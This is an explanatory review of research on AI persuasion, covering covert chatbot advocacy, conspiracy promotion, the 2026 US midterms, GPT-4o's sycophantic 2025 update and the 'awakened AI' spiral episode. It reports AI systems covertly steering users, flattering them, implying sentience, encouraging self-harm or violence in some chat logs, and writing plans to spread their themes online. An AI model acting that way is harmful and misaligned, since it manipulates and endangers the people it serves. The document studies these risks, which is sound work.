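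A chatbot can also steer a choice that a person was going to make anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Among participants who used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Those who used this chatbot were no more likely than the others to swap their book for a dollar, so they seem to have valued what they chose.

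### AI against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers then tested AI against people with a record of persuading others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a human or an AI. Three of the experiments measured agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift compared with a neutral conversation:

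| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and no individual persuader clearly beat the AI.

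The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much and how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

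This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the effect. The researchers reduced the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims all at once, and long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. They also didn't test whether the explanation holds for actions. In the petition experiments, more information did not lead to more signatures.

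The fourth experiment did measure an action. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Canvassers would probably do better in person, where rapport may count for more. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI on donations.

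### How much tailoring adds

The largest study of personalized chatbot persuasion suggests that fitting arguments to each person is a minor factor in how well a chatbot persuades, at least for attitudes. If it were the main factor, an operator would need information about each person it wanted to persuade.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such information along with facts like age and party, or used the information to select the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more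 than one point. Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Added effect on attitudes (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing with stored information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting each reply from an open model with a second model trained to predict persuasiveness | 2.32 |
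| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | 3.50 |

Another experiment appeared to find a much larger gain. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates that weren't ties, so its odds of winning were about 81% better than even. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that without this information GPT-4's advantage was only about 21%, which could have been due to chance.

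The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The true figure behind the 81% estimate could be anywhere from 26% to 161%, so a fairly small gain from tailoring would also fit the debate results. The larger study had about 85 times as many participants, so it can measure small effects far more precisely. The studies also used different measures, and a change in the odds of winning can look large even when average opinion has moved by only a few points.

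Results for donations are mixed too. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed about 1,300 Americans short charity appeals that were tailored to their age group, sex, politics and religiosity, tailored to the wrong kind of person, or written for everyone. Correct tailoring made the appeals more effective in one experiment, and wrong tailoring made them less effective in the other. An operator with poor data might therefore do better not to tailor. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives one reason for such uneven results, taken from earlier work by Teeny and Matz. Matching a message to someone's age or sex should help only if that trait affects how they think about the subject.

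These experiments all tested the use of information that the writer or model had before starting. A chatbot can also adapt to what a person tells it during the conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models do this, includes a dialogue in which the other speaker objects that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model infers that practical points will work better than principles and starts to explain what protests achieve.

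In the study of 76,977 people, even the models without stored information could adapt in this way. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding stored information about someone to a model that is already talking to them, not the full effect of responding to an individual. Conversations shifted attitudes 41–52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain may come from adapting, but the conversations also lasted about nine minutes and could include many more facts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some participants equally long conversations in which the AI ignored what they wrote.

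There is less evidence on whether adapting a conversation makes people more likely to act. The closest test comes from the petition experiment, where one strategy let the model choose its techniques during the conversation. This strategy gained 2.5 points more than the best single technique, but it also had more techniques to use, so the gain may not come from adapting. Adjusting a conversation's style seems to have little effect on what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations.

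The small effect of personalization suggests that people mostly respond to the same argument in a similar way. If different people needed very different arguments, personalization should have helped a lot. However, research on conspiracy theories shows that some people respond more strongly than others.

### False beliefs, corrections and warnings

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects.

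Participants varied in how easily the AI could change their beliefs. The researchers estimated that arguing for a theory rather than against it would make a difference of 17.5 points in belief among the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points among the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference, so the same approach could work across groups with very different views.

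An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking stayed at about 11. In some conversations, the model set out the facts and argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Of four newer models, only GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade. The increase in belief was also reversible in the short term. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

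Again, a change in belief did not always change behaviour. In the last of the four studies, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted a theory, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but willingness to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues think that people may worry about their reputation if they share something that turns out to be false. That worry would hinder contagion, because people who keep a new belief private cannot pass it on.

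A warning may also weaken persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a political conversation that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Telling participants in addition which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI.

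The effect of warnings on action is less clear. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot would promote certain titles and labelled those titles "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may resist book recommendations less than political arguments. In both experiments, the warning came just before the conversation, and users who see the same notice every day might stop reading it.

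### How long the effects last

In the study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. A later follow-up to the contests with human experts suggests that most of the remaining effect also fades. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

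The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. An operator who wanted many people to act on a particular date would therefore have to reach them shortly beforehand, or keep talking to them.

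### Why a shared effect is not a burst

If tailoring adds little, someone could influence a large population without knowing much about anyone in it. A company that gave its chatbot a new instruction could push millions of users in the same direction, even if the wording differed in every conversation. In the book experiment, sponsored titles made up a fifth of the catalogue, but a company could concentrate its sales on a single title by promoting it in every conversation.

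However, pushing people in the same direction doesn't make them act at the same time. Suppose a million people each have one conversation about a petition at some point over 30 days, and it makes them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. That would add 197,000 signatures, an average of about 6,600 a day. If everyone had the conversation on the same day, all 197,000 could arrive that day. The first petition experiment collected its signatures within six days because the researchers ran it for that long and participants could sign as soon as they finished talking.

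Helping people plan when and where to act could, in principle, lead them to act at the same time. If a chatbot encouraged each user to act on the same Saturday, conversations spread over several weeks could lead to a burst of action that day. The petition experiments did not test this, since nobody had to wait before signing. Signing a petition is also safe to do alone, unlike joining a protest. Users would have to stay motivated until the chosen day, and the follow-ups suggest that motivation from a single conversation may fade.

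All of these experiments also paid people to take part. The petition study paid about £12 an hour, and most people would probably ignore an unexpected invitation to discuss nuclear disarmament with a chatbot. If one person in 50 accepted, an effect of 19.7 points among those who talked would be only 0.4 points across everyone invited, about the same as the effect of Facebook's message on turnout in 2010. This is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already use, because they start the conversations themselves, but it can usually raise a cause only when the subject comes up.

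The actions also required little effort or money. Signing took a minute or so, and the donations came out of small bonuses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds investing a bonus and buying a health supplement, but these are still much smaller commitments than moving one's savings or risking arrest. Effects were smaller for giving money than for signing petitions, which suggests that they may shrink as actions require more sacrifice, although the donations to Save the Children show that an AI can sometimes substantially change how much people give when the sums are small.

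Finally, most of the results come from single conversations. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of hearing the same case. An eight-week experiment comes closer to how people use chatbots.

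## Eight weeks of covert persuasion and the 2026 US midterms

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot for eight weeks and let the subject come up on its own, whereas in most AI persuasion experiments the AI starts arguing as soon as the conversation begins. The covert arguments had very little effect on average. The result appeared on 26 November, three weeks after the first US midterm elections since the release of ChatGPT. Campaigns that used AI to text voters in those elections had trouble getting replies.

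### The eight-week experiment

Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

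Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a random person from the covert group would be closer to the chatbot's side than a random person from the control group 51% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who had the open conversation.

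The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, though adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce this. By the same reasoning, the true effect could be around 0.1, still much less than 0.36.

One conversation was enough to change people's minds in the third group, which rules out the explanation that opinions about this policy were fixed.

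### Why one open conversation did more

Openness itself probably didn't help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reports an experiment run in the UK in July 2026, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when it discloses its intent to persuade. Secrecy should therefore have given the covert chatbot an advantage.

A more likely reason is that people in the open conversation heard much more argument, because they discussed the policy from start to finish. Users of the covert chatbot heard about it only when it came up, and most people probably ask a chatbot about work or cooking far more often than about economic policy. The 0.034 is an average across the whole group, including anyone who never mentioned the subject.

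Two different accounts fit that average. One person in ten may have raised the policy, and the chatbot may have persuaded each of them as well as an open conversation would have. The average shift would then be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, close to the 0.034 Kalla found. Or everyone may have raised it, but the chatbot could fit in only a sentence or two before returning to the user's question, and so shifted each person by 0.034. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how often the policy came up for each user. Even then, people who often talk about a policy may be harder or easier to persuade than people who don't.

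The choice between the two accounts matters for synchronized behaviour because news can lead many people to raise the same subject at once. Few people ask whether their bank is safe on an ordinary day, but thousands of startups had reason to ask on 9 March 2023. Under the first account, a chatbot with a hidden bias might have almost no influence for months and then a great deal in one morning, while under the second it would have little influence even that morning.

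The e-book experiment gives the first account some support. Everyone in it had come to choose a book, so the chatbot always had a reason to discuss the sponsored titles. Salvi and colleagues also tested a version that concealed its intent, and its users still chose far more sponsored books than people who saw those books in prominent positions. Only 9.5% of its users noticed the bias, compared with 17.9% when the chatbot promoted the books without hiding its intent. But people may care much less about which novel they get than about economic policy.

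The open conversation may also have had an advantage because it came last. The effect of a covert argument from the third week had more than a month to fade, and in the earlier study of 76,977 people, more than half of an AI's effect on political attitudes disappeared within a month.

### What the experiment did not test

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion applies to some of Kalla's own earlier work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

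The conclusion is reasonable for political opinions, but the experiment is weaker evidence about bursts of action. It measured attitudes, and the petition experiments found little sign that the approaches which changed attitudes most also gained the most signatures. The covert chatbot also had to argue against what each person already believed, which is hard. Someone who wanted to start a bank run could instead mobilize customers who already distrusted the bank.

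The result may not apply to other subjects either. People worried about a symptom or a local rumour may have no settled view to defend and may return to the subject every day. A user who asks a chatbot how to vote has also raised the subject themselves.

Emotional dependence could matter too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed personal matters, some discussed impersonal topics, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The researchers asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI or a human, and found that emotional support from AI shifted this preference even in people who had not chosen to receive it. If people change whom they confide in, later advice might influence them more, but the trial did not test political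 persuasion.

Finally, some people have used the same assistant for years. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and feel they had a relationship with them. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot produced little sign of this. But people may trust a chatbot supplied by a researcher less than one they chose themselves, and two months may be too short for the effect to appear.

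### AI texts and AI advertisements

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published a few days before the midterms, describes campaigns that used AI chatbots to reach voters by text. Campaign staff load a chatbot with approved material and tell it how to engage people. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used the technology despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI". He presented the chatbots as another way to make voters feel that someone was listening to them.

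Most voters ignored these messages. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog post that draws on CBS's reporting. Of those who replied, between 10% and 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, compared with the seven minutes that people typically spent discussing a petition, although a text conversation can include long gaps. Other campaigns may have done better or worse.

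Dislike of AI may not be the main reason for the silence. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. AI contact did not clearly make people less willing to take part in the conversation, though it worsened every other outcome. People rated it as less acceptable than human contact and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid future contact. But they were reacting to descriptions and had already agreed to answer a survey, and it is much easier to ignore an actual text.

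Campaigns spent far more visibly on AI-made advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 of them by 4 September. By 21 October, spending had reached $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had helped make them. The midterm total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Some of the autumn growth may come from researchers finding ads they had missed earlier. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

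This spending is weak evidence about private persuasion. Many people see the same AI-generated video advertisement, and it cannot answer their objections. AI may have made the videos cheaper to produce without making them more convincing.

### Did AI change the results?

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion works in experiments but not in the world. Part of the experimental evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli reasons that if AI were equally persuasive outside experiments, there should be signs of it in an election where campaigns had strong reasons to use it.

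Tadepalli found no evidence that AI-generated ads changed many minds in the 2026 US midterms. Campaigns acknowledged that the ads had not been very effective. Republicans, who paid for most of them, lost heavily. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained support late in the campaign and done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to the failure of foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT.

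The polling argument is weak. Polls can be wrong because supporters of one party are less willing to answer them, or because pollsters misjudge who will vote. An error of four points could easily hide a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Ads that persuaded people in September would also have affected October polls, so they would not have produced a surprise on election day. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads.

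Chen and colleagues' 2025 study suggests how small the effect could be. In their first experiment, a three-minute video and a conversation with a chatbot each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive if it were shown as a YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Applying the median to the 5-point effect leaves 0.7 points, which is too small to detect by comparing polls with election results.

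Parsi and some other candidates used AI to text voters, and Parsi's party did four points better than the polls predicted. By the same reasoning, someone could absurdly credit the texts for those four points. To measure either effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters or districts received its AI messages, as Facebook did with its voting message in 2010.

The results do make an enormous effect unlikely, such as a ten-point national swing towards the party that bought most of the ads. But Tadepalli's best evidence is the reply rate, because it directly measures whether people reply at all. Experiments skip this step because their participants have already agreed to a long conversation, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion".

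### The arithmetic of reach

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. The effect across a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them.

Suppose a campaign texts 10 million people. At a reply rate of 1.7%, 170,000 of them will converse with its chatbot. If each conversation raises the chance of some action by 19.7 percentage points, as in the second petition experiment, the campaign gains about 33,500 extra actions, or 0.33% of the people it messaged. The total is much smaller if a single reply doesn't count as a conversation:

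| Who has a real conversation | Number of people | Extra actions | Share of everyone messaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies | 170,000 | about 33,500 | 0.33% |
| Only those who stay for an hour or more | 17,000–34,000 | about 3,350–6,700 | 0.03–0.07% |

Even the second row may be too high for voting or going to a protest, which take more effort than signing a petition.

Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot, and it did no better than the campaign at starting conversations. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, it would start 1.1 million conversations. The 5-point effect that remained after five weeks would turn those conversations into about 57,000 votes.

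The study also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for conventional video ads. To be cautious, the researchers assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, the lowest figure any expert gave, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

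One advantage of texting for someone who wants people to act together is that the sender chooses the time. A campaign could send all 10 million messages on the same morning and ask for something people can do immediately. The 33,500 extra actions might then come within hours. That would be enough to flood a politician's office with calls, but they would come from only a tiny fraction of the recipients.

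### Assistants that already have people's attention

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes a more careful case for calm than Tadepalli's. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people. The evidence includes an experiment during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which talking to an AI changed people's candidate preferences more than traditional video ads did. But Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. These obstacles also limit helpful uses, such as persuading people to quit smoking.

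The best answer is that some chatbots already have people's attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main ones had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and many more people use them now. A company that wanted to influence its users would not need to text them and hope they replied. If 10 million people used its assistant and one in ten raised a subject in a given week, a million would discuss it with the assistant, almost six times as many as replied in the texting example.

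Kalla's experiment tested much the same situation, and its result supports Simon's view. People used the covert chatbot for eight weeks, yet it had very little effect. Evidently, people who pay attention to a chatbot for other purposes don't necessarily pay attention to its arguments about economic policy. An assistant that kept steering the conversation towards politics would have more chances to persuade, but its users would be more likely to notice and could switch to another one.

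Even a very small effect can add up across many users, though. Suppose half of those 10 million users oppose a policy, and the assistant covertly argues for it. If Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point holds for them, 50,000 more people would support the policy. That might matter in a close referendum, where everyone votes by the same deadline.

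## Similar beliefs among separate users of GPT-4o in 2025

Kalla's chatbot argued for a chosen position and barely persuaded its users. In the spring of 2025, people using GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, began to report very similar beliefs, though nobody seems to have planned this. Many said their AI had "awakened", and they posted about the same spirals, flames and symbols. Later that year, users who had grown attached to the model campaigned together to save it.

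### The updates of March and April 2025

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times while people were using it. On 27 March 2025, it released a version that its *Model Release Notes* described as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". ChatGPT subscribers got this version first, and free users got it over the following weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more*.

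On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out another update. It told users to expect "subtle changes", but the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

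OpenAI traced the fault to how it had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably rewarded agreement.

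Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, so the company launched it. The user trial measured ratings and usage, and a flattering model could do well on both.

The same update reached a very large number of users, but its effect on their behaviour is unknown. OpenAI's two posts describe how the model answered and contain no data on whether more users acted on impulse during those days.

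### Users who said their AI had awakened

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) is the main source on the "awakened" AIs. Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of user accounts, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user reported in April that ChatGPT had awakened, or that some entity had emerged in their conversations. In May they introduced it on Reddit, usually with a long statement the AI had written about its own consciousness. The user then posted mostly about the AI instead of their earlier interests.

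These users called themselves and their AI a "dyad" and signed off jointly with strings of emoji or alchemical symbols. The AI-written texts repeatedly mentioned "the Spiral", a symbol of unity and growth, and "the Flame", a term for the AI's self-awareness. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. GPT-4o appeared to have started the vast majority of them.

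Most of these users were not psychotic. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. To Lopez's surprise, sexual or romantic roleplay with an AI did not seem to matter.

Some users then started projects with their AI. Some wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to awaken a similar character in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files for restoring a particular character in a new chat or a different model. Others founded online communities, published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez first called these projects a "very consistent development", but CivAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Parasitic AI*, reported them in about 30% of cases. Nearly all of this activity took place online, and it was spread over months.

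Lopez read everything without AI help, but no second reader checked which accounts fitted the pattern. Searching for spirals tends to turn up people who post about spirals, and the survey could not include users who kept similar conversations to themselves.

The survey also doesn't show what share of users were affected. Lopez cites a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so if 1,000 accounts fitted the pattern, that would be one for every 190,000 daily users, though the true number of cases could be far higher. Most of the cases involved GPT-4o, but Lopez cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have produced most of them even if every model were equally prone to this behaviour.

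Lopez describes many of these AI characters as parasites, because they reinforce false beliefs and prompt users to spread them. One commenter objected that the users' own beliefs explain most of what they did. A person who thinks they have met a suffering mind has an obvious reason to tell others about it, just as a Christian has a reason to share the Bible. This seems to explain why people posted, but it doesn't explain why so many of them came to hold such similar beliefs in the same few weeks.

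### A common driver or contagion?

If GPT-4o was a common cause of the beliefs, users who had no contact with each other should have received similar material from it, starting when an update reached them. The beliefs should instead have appeared among people who shared prompts or used the same forums if they spread from person to person.

The timing suggests a common cause. The surge began within days of the 27 March update, which Lopez considers the main cause, and too early for the sycophantic version to have started it. It also began before ChatGPT could remember past chats, a feature Lopez dates to 10 April, although some users said this memory had contributed.

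Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had thought were their own private insights, and suspected theft. Their surprise suggests that they had not picked up the ideas on a forum. Lopez also reports that GPT-4o produces the spiral themes with little encouragement and no seed prompt. Anthropic, a rival company, found that when copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no users involved, their conversations also tended to drift towards mysticism, and one message contained rows of spiral emoji. If models from both companies share this tendency, it may come from the kind of text they both learned from, and the March update may only have made it easier to trigger.

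Events after August are weaker evidence. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, and by the following March about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. But people may have lost interest anyway over those seven months, and Lopez does not report how many were stopping before August.

The beliefs certainly also spread between users to some extent. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed prompt from elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half of them worked, even on GPT-5. Users also pasted their chatbots' messages into one another's discussions and took the replies back to their own chatbots, so a phrase could pass from one AI to another through two people. The messages in one such exchange were in base64, an encoding that few people can read unaided. They included a plan to spread the ideas through three posts a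 day on X (formerly Twitter) and one on Reddit. It is unclear whether anyone followed the plan.

Similarities between the users may also explain part of the pattern. Spirals, flames and awakenings were common in New Age writing long before chatbots. People who share an interest in mysticism may ask similar questions, get similar answers and gather in the same forums, even without anyone influencing anyone else.

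The best guess is that a change to the model started the surge, while forums spread a common vocabulary and kept it going, much as German tic patients first copied one YouTuber and then posted videos of their own. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that takes the contagion view further, proposes a way to test it. The essay argues that the pattern of text reproduces, not the AI character, so the pattern should evolve. By late 2026 there should be distinct strains, some suited to public forums and others to long private relationships, and the spirals should be giving way to other imagery. If everything still looked the same, that would count against the theory and would be expected if the themes came mainly from the models.

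OpenAI's own records could come much closer to settling the matter:

| What to check | If the model was a common driver | If the beliefs spread by contagion |
|---|---|---|
| When the themes first appear in a user's chats | Soon after the update reached that user | After the user pasted in a shared prompt |
| Who mentions them first | Usually the model | Usually the user |
| Subscribers and free users | Subscribers first, because they got the update first | No gap that matches the rollout |
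| Users who never paste in other people's text | Affected about as often as similar users who do | Rarely affected |

Outside researchers cannot run the 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so they cannot test whether it brought up spirals more readily than the version before it. OpenAI stopped offering developers the continually updated version on 17 February 2026, and the latest fixed copy dates from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

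### Chat logs from 19 users

Private chat logs give a much closer view than Reddit posts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had an AI model label the logs. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements.

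| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages showing some form of sycophancy | more than 70% |
| Chatbot messages giving the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot messages implying that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% |
| User messages showing delusional thinking | 15.5% |

The first figure needs some care because Moore and colleagues counted restating and building on a user's point as sycophancy, which ordinary helpful chatbots also do. The responses to people in crisis are more worrying. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbot responded to such messages by discouraging self-harm or pointing to help in 56.4% of cases, but it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In another 82 messages, users expressed thoughts of violence against others, which the chatbot encouraged in 33.3%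 of cases and discouraged in 16.7%.

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may both express more romantic interest and talk for longer.

The sample illustrates severe cases but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Participants volunteered through a survey or came from a support group for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred some of them. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

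The logs give only limited support to the idea of a common driver. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and every participant discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with the chatbot at least four times. But four mentions is a very low threshold, because the average log contains more than 20,000 messages and the category is broad enough to include superintelligence and metaphysics.

The participants also differed in what they believed and did. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One tried to found a church. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs. Two felt they had to take their discoveries to the authorities or the media. The chatbots praised and encouraged most of them in much the same way, but each conversation built on that user's own ideas. Personalization can therefore work against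 synchronized behaviour, since encouraging people's different ideas pushes them towards different actions.

### OpenAI's estimates of affected users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as the internet ethicist Irina Raicu noted. On that basis, the two groups would contain about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

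Even a small error rate could change these numbers a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in every 2,000, false positives would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The company acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

Even an accurate count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because some people in any large population have psychosis or mania. It also could not show whether cases jumped in April, because OpenAI made the estimate after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. Weekly figures from before and after 27 March would be far more useful. OpenAI warned that later estimates might not be comparable with these, because its methods were still changing.

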